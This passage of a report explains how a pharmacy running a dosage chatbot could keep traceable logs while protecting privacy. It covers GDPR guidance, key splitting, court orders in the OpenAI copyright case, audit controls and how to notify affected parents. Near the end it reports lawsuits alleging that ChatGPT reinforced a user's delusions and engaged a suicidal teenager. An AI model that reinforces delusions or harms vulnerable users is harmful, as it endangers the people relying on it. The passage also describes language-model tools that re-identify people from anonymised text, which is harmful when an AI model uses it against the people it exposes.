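A separate team inside the company is the cheapest option. The EDPB suggests vetted staff, a separate section of the network and a hardware security module, which is a device that can use a key without releasing it. These measures work well against curious colleagues and a hacker who reaches only the log. They are less effective against the company itself, because one senior manager may be able to give orders to both teams. A pharmacy with four employees might have too few staff for a second team.

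An outside trustee is more independent, and the EDPB describes a dental implant register that uses one. The dentist sends the implant data to the register and the patient's name to the trustee, with the same temporary code on both. The trustee assigns a permanent code and tells the register which temporary code it replaces, and everyone deletes the temporary code. The register can then follow an implant for years without having the patient's name, and the trustee has no medical details.

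In a variant, the trustee wouldn't learn the names either. The pharmacy would use its own key to turn each account number into a code, and the trustee would use another key to turn that code into a second one. Neither could trace a log entry without the other. But the chatbot's servers would still process the account and the question together while answering, so even this variant protects only stored entries.

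The pharmacy also has to decide whether the trustee may refuse a request. The EDPB allows for a trustee that can decide independently, on legal or ethical grounds, whether to reverse a code. Such a trustee could stop the pharmacy from using the log for marketing, but it could also delay a genuine warning. The contract should at least set a response time, because a parent who is giving a child too much medicine on a Friday evening needs to be warned before the trustee's office opens on Monday.

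The third option is to split the key among several people. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 42. The pharmacy picks a line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at 42, such as y = 42 + 7x, and gives three people one point each, (1, 49), (2, 56) and (3, 63). Any two of them can draw the line through their points and read off 42. One person alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single point reveals nothing about the key.

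The pharmacy might give shares to its chief pharmacist, its data protection officer and an outside lawyer. If each had an independent 5% chance of being unreachable, the pharmacy would fail to assemble two shares about 0.7% of the time. Requiring all three would raise the failure rate to about 14%, which is too high for an urgent warning.

Key splitting works best with public-key encryption, since the pharmacy rarely needs the private key. An HMAC key is harder to split because the chatbot uses it all day to write new codes. The pharmacy could use a new key each day, split it at midnight, and erase the working copy. To trace the faulty release, the holders would rebuild only 10 daily keys and leave the rest of the 90-day log coded. Attackers could steal the keys from the computer that rebuilds them, so it should be offline.

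### Deleting the link by destroying the key

An operator can cut the link between a log and its users by destroying the linking key. This helps because logs tend to spread into backups and test systems, where individual entries are hard to find and delete. With daily keys, the pharmacy could destroy each key after 90 days, and the codes made with that key could no longer be linked to users in any copy of the log.

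Destroying the key works only if no copy survives and nobody can recreate it. Some systems calculate each day's key from a single master key, so anyone with the master key could recreate a daily key after it was destroyed. The pharmacy should generate each daily key at random instead.

Destroying the key doesn't necessarily make the log anonymous, as the EDPB stresses. Suppose a log entry has the time 09:14:07, and the web server recorded that only one account was using the dosage page at that second. The pharmacy could identify the parent without the key. It should delete the server's records on the same schedule as the key, or store only the hour in the log. It would still know which release gave each answer, because the log records the release in a separate field.

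A shared key also makes erasure requests harder to handle. If one parent asks the pharmacy to erase their data, the pharmacy can't destroy the day's key without losing the link to everyone else who asked about a dose that day. It would have to use the keys to find that parent's entries and delete them individually. With a lookup table, it could cut the link by deleting the parent's row, though it would still have to delete the entries if they could identify the family without the row.

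### Letting each phone check for itself

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built a system that could warn people without a central list of who had met whom. Phones broadcast random-looking codes over Bluetooth and changed them several times an hour. Each phone stored the codes it received from nearby phones. If someone tested positive and agreed to share the result, their phone uploaded the keys used to generate its recent codes. Other phones downloaded those keys, recreated the codes and checked them against the ones they had stored. If a match indicated close enough contact, the phone warned its owner.

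The pharmacy could adapt this idea by having its software give each answer a random code, save that code on the parent's phone, and keep the dose and the code in a central log with no user code. After finding the fault, the pharmacy would publish the codes of the 1,000 wrong answers. At 16 bytes per code, the list would be only 16 kilobytes. Each phone would download it and show a warning if it found a match. Unlike storing whole answers on phones and publishing a rule for spotting the fault, this would let pharmacists examine the answers centrally and handle cases that no simple rule covers.

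The phone would have to download the corrections for all 1,000 answers along with the codes. If it requested only the correction it needed, the pharmacy would learn from the request which parent had received that answer.

The privacy protection would still be weaker than in the pandemic system, where phones exchanged codes directly, so the server never received information about who had met whom. An AI service produces every answer itself and can usually identify the account receiving it. Parents would therefore have to trust the pharmacy not to record which account received which answer.

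Another limit is that a warning reaches only people who still have their codes. Wymant and colleagues estimated in 2021 that about 28% of people in England and Wales regularly used the pandemic app there, and that it prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last three months of 2020. An app that reaches only some people can still slow an epidemic, because preventing one infection also protects other people. A wrong dose isn't contagious, so warning one family doesn't protect another whose phone has lost its codes. People who use an AI service through another company's product may never have had the codes.

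As with answers saved on phones, the pharmacy wouldn't know which parents the warning hadn't reached, so it couldn't call them. The method therefore suits faults where a missed warning would be unfortunate but not dangerous. For a serious overdose, it works better alongside a traceable log than in place of one.

### How free text defeats coding

A code replaces the name in the account field, but people also put names in their questions. A parent might write, "Mia starts at St Anne's on Monday and has just been diagnosed with Dravet syndrome." Dravet syndrome is a rare form of epilepsy, so someone at the school could recognise the child even if the pharmacy removed her name.

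AOL, then a large internet company, demonstrated this problem in August 2006, when it published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users for researchers. It had replaced each username with a number. Within days, two *New York Times* reporters had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in Lilburn and for several people with the surname Arnold. AOL withdrew the data and apologised, but others had already copied it.

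AOL used one number for all of a person's searches over three months. If it had used a new number for each search, the reporters would have struggled to connect the search for landscapers with the searches for the surname. But separate numbers wouldn't have protected someone who typed their own name and illness in a single search.

Arnold's searches also gave a misleading picture of her health. She told the reporters that she often looked up medical conditions for friends. A stranger reading the pharmacy's log could similarly attribute a sister's illness to a parent.

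Identifying Arnold took reporting, but language models can now do much of that work with little effort. In January 2026, Tianshi Li reported a test on interviews that Anthropic had published without the participants' names. Li gave 24 interviews with scientists to widely available AI tools that could search the web. The tools linked six of the interviews to specific scientific papers and in some cases identified the person interviewed.

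Lermen and colleagues tested the approach on a larger scale in February 2026. Their software used language models to extract identifying details from the writing of pseudonymous internet users, find candidates with similar details and compare the most likely ones. At best, it found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without language models found almost none of the true matches.

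These results probably overstate the danger for a short question about a dose. Scientists who discuss their research have usually published papers about it, and many of the internet users in the larger test had written a lot. A parent's single question contains fewer details to search for. A month of full conversations could contain many, though, and the same concern applies to the 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations that a US court ordered OpenAI to disclose in a copyright case. In its draft anonymisation guidelines, the EDPB also expects AI agents to make re-identification quicker and cheaper.

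Software can remove names from text, but it misses some. If parents typed 2,000 names in a month and the software caught 98% of them, 40 would remain. It would also need to detect descriptions that may identify someone, such as "the only vet in the village". The safest solution is not to store free text, which is another advantage of the minimal entry. If the pharmacy keeps the text for 30 days to find unexpected faults, it should store the text separately under a different code and let fewer people read it.

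### Why anonymous records can't trace anyone

Full anonymisation protects people better than any code, because no linking key exists for a thief to steal. The EDPB's draft guidelines offer three tests. Data that pass all of them are safely anonymous:

- No record isolation: no combination of details belongs to only one person.
- No linkage: nobody can match a record with information about the same person elsewhere.
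- No inference: nobody can use the data to work out something specific and meaningful about a particular person.

Data that fail a test may still prove anonymous on closer analysis. The pharmacy's minimal entries would probably fail the first test, because an entry that combines a child's age, weight, drug and time of question may well be unique, even without a user code.

The pharmacy could pass more easily by keeping only totals, such as "release 3.1 gave 1,000 excessive doses of Drug A". But comparing totals can still reveal details about a person or a small group. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reports that its six engineers earn €550,000 between them, and another report shows that five of them earn €480,000. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Similarly, if the pharmacy published one total for a county and another for the county without one village,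 readers could work out how many wrong answers went to that village.

Anonymisation and tracing are incompatible by definition. The EDPB describes identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that allows different treatment. Warning 800 parents and not the other 199,200 users treats them differently. A log that lets the pharmacy do this is therefore personal data in the pharmacy's hands, however good its codes are.

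Once the pharmacy has given up on tracing, it could still use anonymous totals to measure how often each release made mistakes and to choose a better retention period for later logs. Until then, it must not describe the coded log as anonymous, because the EDPB tells controllers to avoid words such as "anonymous" and "de-identified" for data that can still identify people. Anonymising health data also needs a legal basis and an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR, though the ones that covered the original log will usually still apply if the purpose hasn't changed.

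### Whether coded data are personal for everyone who holds them

The pharmacy may want to share its coded log, for example with a university that studies dosing errors. Whether the GDPR then applies to the university depends partly on a case about Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank. After the bank's rescue in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*, the SRB had replaced the names with random codes that only it could link back to people.

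Some of those people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) agreed, but the EU's General Court annulled its decision. In September 2025, the Court of Justice overturned the General Court's judgment and sent the case back, according to the official notice of CJEU's *Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

The Court's press release, CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), explains that coded data are not always personal data for everyone who holds them, because coding may prevent anyone other than the controller from identifying people. But the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, and depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB therefore had to tell people about Deloitte even if Deloitte couldn't identify them. The pharmacy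 would likewise have to tell parents that it shares the log with a university, even if the university sees only codes.

The EDPB's draft anonymisation guidelines apply this ruling to different kinds of holders. For the pharmacy's log, the results would be roughly these:

| Who holds the coded log | Personal data for that holder? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy's quality-control staff | Yes | The pharmacy as a whole can trace the users |
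| A cloud company that stores it on the pharmacy's instructions | Yes | The pharmacy's ability to identify people counts |
| A university that does its own research and can't identify anyone | Possibly not | The university's own ability counts |
| The same university, if it is likely to pass the log to someone who can identify the users | Yes | The EDPB counts what the next recipient can do |

A contract in which the university promised not to identify anyone would not be enough. The EDPB doesn't treat such a promise as equivalent to a legal ban, since the parties can change or ignore it. The EDPB also warns against relying on a recipient's lack of motive, because motives can change and identification can happen by accident.

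The rule for the cloud company is open to dispute. The law firm blog Inside Privacy (2026) called it striking because the SRB case was about sharing data with a company that worked on the SRB's behalf, although the Court couldn't take that into account. If the EDPB keeps the rule, a trustee that only follows the pharmacy's instructions will have to treat even the coded data as personal.

Both sets of guidelines could still change. The EDPB (2025) took comments on the pseudonymisation guidelines until 28 February 2025, more than six months before the SRB judgment. Their statement that coded data remain personal even when another party holds the key now needs qualifying. The board was still working on them a year later, after a stakeholder meeting, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026). The consultation on the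 anonymisation guidelines closed on 30 October 2026.

Coding the log helps the pharmacy even though the log remains personal data. The EDPB accepts that good coding can count in a controller's favour when the controller relies on legitimate interests. If a thief steals the log without the key, coding may also reduce the harm enough that the pharmacy doesn't have to notify users, though it would have to check whether the remaining fields identify anyone. But reversing the codes without permission is itself a personal data breach.

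### What "watertight separation" requires

The Court of Justice set a demanding standard for separating identities from other data in *La Quadrature du Net* (C-470/21), decided in April 2024. The case concerned Hadopi, a French authority that sent warnings to people whose internet connections had been used to share copyrighted films and music. Copyright holders collected the connections' IP addresses, and Hadopi asked internet providers for the subscribers' names.

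The Court accepted that a country could require providers to keep everyone's IP addresses for this purpose, but only if the storage rules ensured a "genuinely watertight" separation between identities, IP addresses and other communications data, kept in a secure system. Providers could link an address to a name only through a technical process that preserved the separation, and a public authority other than the one requesting the names had to check the system regularly.

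The ruling covers data that the state orders telecoms companies to keep, so it doesn't bind a pharmacy that chooses to keep a log. It is still a useful standard for judging such a log. Two tables in the same database would clearly fall short if one administrator could open both. Separate systems with different administrators, a key that neither of them controls, and regular outside checks would come much closer to meeting it.

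The two cases also differ in a way that favours stricter rules for the pharmacy. The Court allowed Hadopi to obtain a name fairly easily because a name and an IP address alone reveal little about someone's life. The pharmacy, however, learns about a child's medicine as soon as it links a name to a log entry.

The Court was more cautious about repeated linking, because each new link could reveal more about the person's tastes and private life. A court or independent body had to review the request before Hadopi could link the same person to copyrighted works for a third time, and the review could not be fully automated. The pharmacy could similarly require its key team to get approval from someone outside the team before tracing an account for a third time. That person would have to be available at short notice, because the third fault could be the most dangerous.

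## Guarding the logs against other uses

The pharmacy built its log so that staff could start with a wrong answer and find the parent who received it. Police, opposing lawyers, advertisers and thieves could use the same link. Having different people hold the log and the linking key protects the log from most thieves. It does much less against a court order or a change of company policy, because the pharmacy can still reverse its own codes.

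### Police requests

In October 2025, Forbes reported what it called the first known US federal search warrant for OpenAI's data on a ChatGPT user. Homeland Security agents were trying to identify the administrator of a child abuse website. He had told an undercover agent about two of his ChatGPT prompts, one of which was about what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. The warrant required OpenAI to identify whoever had typed the prompts and to hand over account details and other conversations. OpenAI supplied some data, but the agents identified their suspect from other things he had said.

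The agents went from a piece of text to an account, as the pharmacy would when tracing a wrong dose. Few people would object to that search. But the pharmacy could also, on request, search its log for everyone who had asked about large doses of a sedative, and most of those people would be innocent.

According to Forbes, OpenAI received 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024 and disclosed information from 132 accounts. That averages about two accounts per request, though one very broad request could have covered many of them.

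The pharmacy should insist on a warrant or its legal equivalent, challenge any request that isn't limited to particular accounts or outputs, and tell the user about the request unless the law forbids it. Keeping minimal entries also helps, because the pharmacy then has no stored conversations to hand over.

### Theft and accidental exposure

In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed the database after Wiz reported it, but Wiz could not say whether anyone else had already found it.

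Nobody had to break in, so an attacker wouldn't have needed much skill. The pharmacy should keep its log off the public internet and pay outside testers to look for it there. Prompt deletion limits the damage if they miss something. A thief would get about four times as many entries from a one-year log as from a 90-day one.

### Training and advertising

The operator itself may be tempted to use the log for other purposes. Dosage questions could help it train a better chatbot, and a list of parents whose children take epilepsy drugs would be valuable to advertisers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to personalise advertisements from that December, with no way to opt out. It excluded some sensitive subjects, including health, and didn't initially apply the change in the EU or the UK.

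Under the GDPR, the pharmacy could reuse its log only for a purpose compatible with the original one, and it would still need an exception for health data. Selling advertisements isn't compatible with warning parents about wrong doses. Training the chatbot on the log is a closer case, because a better model might make fewer dosing errors, but the pharmacy could test and improve the chatbot with invented questions instead.

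General terms of service are a poor place to set limits on how the log is used. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the plaintiff had accepted terms allowing it to disclose prompts to third parties. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, two users in another proposed class action allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy while outside companies reviewed millions of chats. The pharmacy should put its ban on training and advertising in the short notice beside the chat box, where parents will see it. It should also block its training and marketing systems from reading the log, so that reuse would require a deliberate change.

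### How a copyright case stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

Lawsuits are harder to guard against, because a court can override the operator's policy and the user's wishes. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their AI models and that ChatGPT sometimes reproduced the articles. A federal court in New York now handles this case together with similar ones from other news organisations and authors. The news organisations wanted OpenAI to keep ChatGPT's stored answers, because those answers could show how often it copied articles.

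They asked for an order in January 2025. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who manages the exchange of evidence, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats users had asked it to delete. OpenAI did not say in its later responses whether it would, according to Wang (2025), in *Order*. On 13 May she directed OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" all output logs it would otherwise delete, including those it was deleting because of users' requests or privacy laws. This was a legal hold, a duty to preserve data for a lawsuit or investigation. OpenAI might have got a narrower hold if it had proposed a workable one in January.

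The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order* (2025) of 16 May records OpenAI's objection that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the relatively few it deleted could add little. OpenAI also objected that the hold broke its commitment to remove deleted chats within 30 days. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that the hold covered its consumer plans, its Team plan and most API customers, but not its Enterprise and Edu customers or those with zero data retention. OpenAI kept the data in a separate system that only a small, audited legal and security team could open.

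District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the hold on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. He may be right about some users, but the hold also covered people who had deleted a chat about a divorce or a child's illness.

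The general duty ended on 26 September 2025 by agreement between the parties. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) made two exceptions:

- OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.
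- It had to go on preserving logs from accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, most of them apparently news sites, wherever the requests came from.

The stipulation gives no reason for the European exemption. One likely reason is that an American court order doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. For the four and a half months before the exemption, OpenAI kept European users' deleted chats too.

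### The 20 million conversations

The news organisations also wanted to read users' chats. They first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion conversations, then asked the court for 120 million, and eventually accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI drew the sample from chats between December 2022 and November 2024. According to the law firm Anderson Kill, the sample did not include temporary or deleted chats, so it was different from the set of chats that OpenAI had to save in 2025.

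In October 2025, OpenAI said it would search the sample and produce only the relevant conversations. Wang ordered it to produce all 20 million on 7 November and refused to reconsider in early December. Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026.

Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains why the judges found users' privacy adequately protected. OpenAI had reduced the sample from tens of billions of chats to 20 million and was removing identifying details, and a protective order restricted how the parties could use the chats. Stein distinguished the chats from the secretly recorded phone calls in a case OpenAI relied on, because ChatGPT's users had "voluntarily submitted their communications" (quoted in National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026). The judges also held that chats without any copied articles were relevant, because they could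 help OpenAI show that its use of the articles was fair.

The most detailed statement of the case against the orders is in a December brief by OpenAI (2025). It made four main arguments:

- Removing names doesn't remove secrets. OpenAI's software wasn't designed to delete medical details, trading strategies or confidential computer code that didn't identify anyone directly.
- The users weren't parties to the case and had no opportunity to object. Wang had, however, protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure.
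- Almost none of the chats mattered. The news organisations' own estimate was that between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations were directly relevant, which would be 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.
- A less intrusive method was available. OpenAI could search for passages copied from articles, hand over the matches, and use software to classify the other chats by topic without anyone reading them.

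Wang pointed to another copyright case, in which Anthropic produced five million prompts and answers. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had offered them, so the judge in that case never had to weigh users' privacy. In an earlier letter, OpenAI (2025) argued that no court would make Google hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages.

OpenAI was right about the limits of removing names, and a protective order doesn't stop the first stranger from reading a chat. But under OpenAI's alternative, it would have controlled the search, making it hard for the news organisations to check what it had missed. Stein was reviewing Wang's decision only for clear mistakes, so his finding that her rulings were "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", quoted in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, doesn't mean he would have chosen the same method.

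OpenAI then removed so much that the chats were of little use. Its first version contained more than 19 billion redactions, or roughly 1,000 per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Judge Wang called this "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo it and remove less. The second version followed a week later. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* describes controls meant to stop the Times from copying or printing chats that aren't directly relevant.

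### 88 million more, and a dispute about deletion

On 9 March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. They predate OpenAI's filter to stop ChatGPT reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) described the logs as recently discovered and anonymous, and reported that the parties would discuss privacy protections at a confidential settlement conference.

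In July the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They say that the 88 million chats came from two collections OpenAI had made for its own tests, and that the larger one, of 78 million, existed by June 2023. They accuse OpenAI of telling the court that it couldn't search its logs for their articles when it already had tools to do so.

The news outlets also allege that OpenAI kept deleting chats after the May 2025 order. They say it had to replace more than a million of the 20 million conversations they had selected because it had since deleted the originals. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to tell the jury about the deletions. O'Brien and Noveck (2026), in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. In early November, Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI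 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, wrote that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether the wider case needs a trial.

### What a promise to delete is worth

OpenAI had to keep a ChatGPT conversation that a user deleted on 1 June 2025, though the user had reason to expect it to be gone by early July. If the user was in the United States, OpenAI still had to keep it in October. OpenAI's policy allowed for this because its 30-day promise has an exception for legal and security reasons, but a user could easily overlook the exception. A more honest promise from the pharmacy would be: "We delete this entry after 90 days unless a court orders us to keep it. If that happens, we will tell you here."

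If the news organisations are right, OpenAI also deleted some chats that the court had ordered it to keep. An outsider therefore can't rely on a published policy to know whether a particular chat still exists. Copies make it even harder to know. The 78 million chats had been in a test collection for more than two years before the court ordered OpenAI to produce them. The pharmacy should keep a list of every copy of its log, including test sets and backups, and give them all the same deletion date.

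Keeping a chat doesn't guarantee that anyone can find it, either. OpenAI told the court that it compresses older conversations for long-term storage, leaving only limited details, such as the creation date, searchable. It has to decompress the conversations before it can search their text. If the pharmacy stored its log that way, it could keep all 1,000 wrong answers and still need weeks to find them, so it should practise a full search before it needs one.

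### Controls that an outsider can check

A parent cannot tell whether the pharmacy follows its own rules. An independent auditor or a data protection authority could check this if the pharmacy designs its controls to leave evidence.

| Control | How it works | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-bound access | Staff can search only after entering the number of a fault report or complaint | Choose past searches at random and ask for the report behind each one |
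| Approval by two people | A second person, who doesn't report to the first, must approve each trace | Watch an employee try to run a trace alone |
| A record of every access | The system stores who searched, when, for what, and how many people the search found | Run a test search and look for it in the record |
| Narrow legal hold | Staff keep only the entries a case needs, and delete the rest on time | Count the overdue entries and compare them with the written holds |
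| Ban on training and advertising | Training and marketing systems have no permission to read the log | Inspect the permissions and try to open the log from those systems |
| Public counts of requests | The pharmacy publishes how many requests it received and how many accounts it disclosed | Compare the published figures with the access record and the lawyers' files |

If 5% of past searches had no good reason, a random sample of 20 would have a 64% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance. The auditor should also look separately at searches that found only one person, because staff tracing a faulty release will usually find hundreds of people, while someone spying on a neighbour needs only one. Many of these searches will be for ordinary complaints, which should have a complaint number.

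The access record is useful only if the people who run the log can't edit it, so another team or an outside company should hold a copy. Approval by two people can fail if the second person approves every request without reading it. The auditor can look for this by checking how often that person refuses requests and how quickly they approve them.

Proving that nobody trained a model on the log is harder. An auditor could plant entries about an invented drug and later ask the chatbot about it. A correct answer would be strong evidence of misuse, but failure to answer would prove little, because models don't memorise everything they train on. Checking the log's access permissions is therefore a better test.

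Public counts of requests for the logs should separate police requests from those made in civil lawsuits, and should include refusals. They should also include the number of legal holds in force and the number of entries kept past their deletion date. Those two figures would have shown ChatGPT's users the scale of the 2025 order. Courts sometimes forbid a company to disclose a particular request, but the company can often still include it in a total.

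Suppose a parent sues the pharmacy over a dose from the faulty release. Under a general hold, the pharmacy would stop all deletion, and after a year its log would have grown from the usual 72,000 entries to 364,000. Under a narrow hold, it would copy the 8,000 dosage answers from that release into separate storage and keep deleting the rest as usual, leaving about 80,000 entries in total. The OpenAI agreement of September 2025 moved in this direction by replacing a duty covering nearly all consumer chats with one covering accounts linked to listed domains. The pharmacy should propose a narrow hold with a review date as soon as it expects a claim, since a judge who sees no workable alternative may order it to keep everything.

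A hold can also preserve entries that would help people but stop the operator from using them. OpenAI said it could use its held chats only to meet legal obligations. Under similar terms, a pharmacy that discovered another fault on day 120 might still have the affected parents' entries but not be allowed to use them to call anyone. Its lawyers should therefore ask for an exception for safety warnings, and the pharmacy would need to include that use in its stated purpose under the GDPR.

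### Whether only uncollected data are safe

All these controls can fail, which is the best argument for keeping no log. In Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* (2025), University of Vermont lecturer Ryan Kriger said of chatbot companies, "If they really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". The 2025 hold supports this view, because it didn't affect OpenAI's zero-retention customers, for whom there was nothing to preserve.

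However, users may need the same records to bring a claim against the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint, which relies heavily on months of ChatGPT conversations they found on his phone, alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that in the same conversations ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Without the chats, neither side could show much about what ChatGPT had told him.

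The Raines had the chats because their son hadn't deleted them. Other families may depend on the company's copy. In August 2025, a Connecticut man who had been confiding his delusions to ChatGPT killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, alleging that the chatbot had reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. The estate had videos of some conversations, which he had posted online, but said that OpenAI had refused to provide the full history. Adams was not the user, so her family couldn't retrieve the chats from an account of hers.

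A copy that only the user can read would partly address both concerns. OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025) announced plans for client-side encryption, which would scramble messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI couldn't read them. A court couldn't get readable chats from the company, and a thief who broke into its servers would find only scrambled text. But OpenAI couldn't search those chats for a harmful answer either, and the key might be lost if the user lost their phone or died.

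The pharmacy could encrypt the conversation in this way and keep only the minimal dosage entry in a form it can read. It could also add a digital signature, a code that proves its software produced the answer, to each answer on the parent's phone. The parent would then have evidence the pharmacy couldn't plausibly dispute, even after it deleted the central entry. A parent who had lost the phone would have to ask the pharmacy for its copy within the 90 days before deletion.

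## Finding, notifying and correcting the people affected

By the time a pharmacist confirms the fault, the wrong answers are 40 to 50 days old, and some children may still be taking too much of a drug. Staff will want to start phoning parents at once, but a careless start can lose evidence or send warnings to the wrong people. The pharmacy should work in this order:

1. Suspend deletion of the entries from the faulty release, the daily keys for those 10 days and the contact details of accounts that are about to close. Everything else in the log keeps expiring on schedule.
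2. Write a rule that defines a faulty answer, and ask someone who knows how the system was meant to work to look for mistakes in it.
3. Run the query on the coded entries.
4. Estimate how many affected people the query missed and how many unaffected people it caught.
5. Get approval for re-identification, and have the key team trace only the codes on the list.
6. Notify people, starting with those in most danger.
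7. Correct any records that the wrong answers reached.
8. Compensate people for their losses.
9. Delete the list of names and the entries held back in step 1.

The oldest wrong answer won't reach the 90-day limit for another 40 days, so a pharmacy that works quickly may never need to keep an entry past its normal deletion date. Contact details are more urgent, because a parent could close an account tomorrow. The pharmacy's stated purpose should already cover keeping entries affected by a confirmed fault until it has dealt with them, in case the work overruns, because it can't invoke Article 18 of the GDPR for itself.

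Some of the steps can overlap. If the first query shows that 30 children got more than three times the safe dose, the pharmacy should trace and call their parents the same day, without waiting for the estimates in step 4.

### What an imperfect query costs

Suppose some entries omit the syrup's strength and others give the child's weight only as a broad range. The pharmacy's query then finds 95% of the 800 affected users but also flags 400 users whose answers were fine. A wider query that treats every doubtful entry as faulty might find 99% but wrongly flag 1,500.

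| Whom the pharmacy contacts | Affected users on the list | Affected users missed | Unaffected users alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 800 | 0 | 199,200 |
| Users the query flags | 760 | 40 | 400 |
| Users the wider query flags | 792 | 8 | 1,500 |

Of the 1,160 people on the first list, 400 don't need a warning. If a warning led one in 100 of them to stop taking a correct medicine, four people would be harmed, while the other 760 on the list would get a warning they needed. The pharmacy would also have linked those 400 people's names to their medicine questions unnecessarily, and calling each of them for ten minutes would take 67 hours.

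The wider query finds 32 more affected users but raises 1,100 more false alarms, or 34 for each extra user found. If stopping a medicine were as dangerous as taking the wrong dose, the wider query would be worth using only when fewer than about 3% of the 1,100 people wrongly warned stopped taking theirs. Pharmacists could reduce the false alarms by reading the doubtful entries before anyone traces the users. At three minutes each, 1,500 entries would take five pharmacists two working days. But reading the entries won't help if the missing detail is the strength of the syrup, which only the parent can read off the bottle.

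In practice the pharmacy doesn't know that its query catches 95% of the affected users. It can easily estimate the false matches by checking a random 100 of the flagged users, which should include about 34 whose answers were fine. The missed users are harder to count because they make up only 40 of the 4,840 dosage users the query didn't flag. A random check of 300 has about an 8% chance of finding none of them. If it found none, the pharmacy could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the query had missed no more than about 48 people.

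Complaints offer another check. If 20 parents have sent in screenshots of wrong doses and 19 of them are on the list, the query is probably catching most of the affected users. This check could overstate how many it catches, because people are more likely to complain about glaring errors, which are also the easiest for a query to find.

### England's breast screening letters

In 2018, English health officials wrote to tens of thousands of women unnecessarily because they had misunderstood a fault in breast screening invitations. On 2 May the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that a computer error had kept an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 from receiving their final invitation since 2009. According to Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018), about 150,000 of them had since died, and the failure had shortened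 an estimated 135 to 270 lives.

The number affected then fell to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000 (National Audit Office, 2019). In December the Independent Breast Screening Review (2018), which Hunt had commissioned, concluded that most of the women had not missed an invitation. The software had always selected women by calendar year, so someone invited in the year she turned 68 would normally not hear from the programme again. In November 2013 officials wrote a specification for screening every 36 months until a woman turned 71, but nobody changed the software to match. Public Health England, which investigated, treated the specification as the correct rule and applied it to invitations going back to 2009.

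The agency contacted about 196,000 women. The Review's figures show how much the share who needed a letter depends on the definition:

| Definition of a missed invitation | Women affected | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|
| The 2013 specification, applied from 2009 | 122,000 | 62% |
| The 2013 specification, applied from November 2013 | 67,000 | 34% |
| The rule the software was built to follow | 5,000 | 3% |

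Using the middle definition, the Review concluded that the agency had wrongly told 129,000 women that they might have missed a screening. The 5,000 women in the last row had missed one, mostly because staff made errors with two awkward computer systems or because screening rounds ran late.

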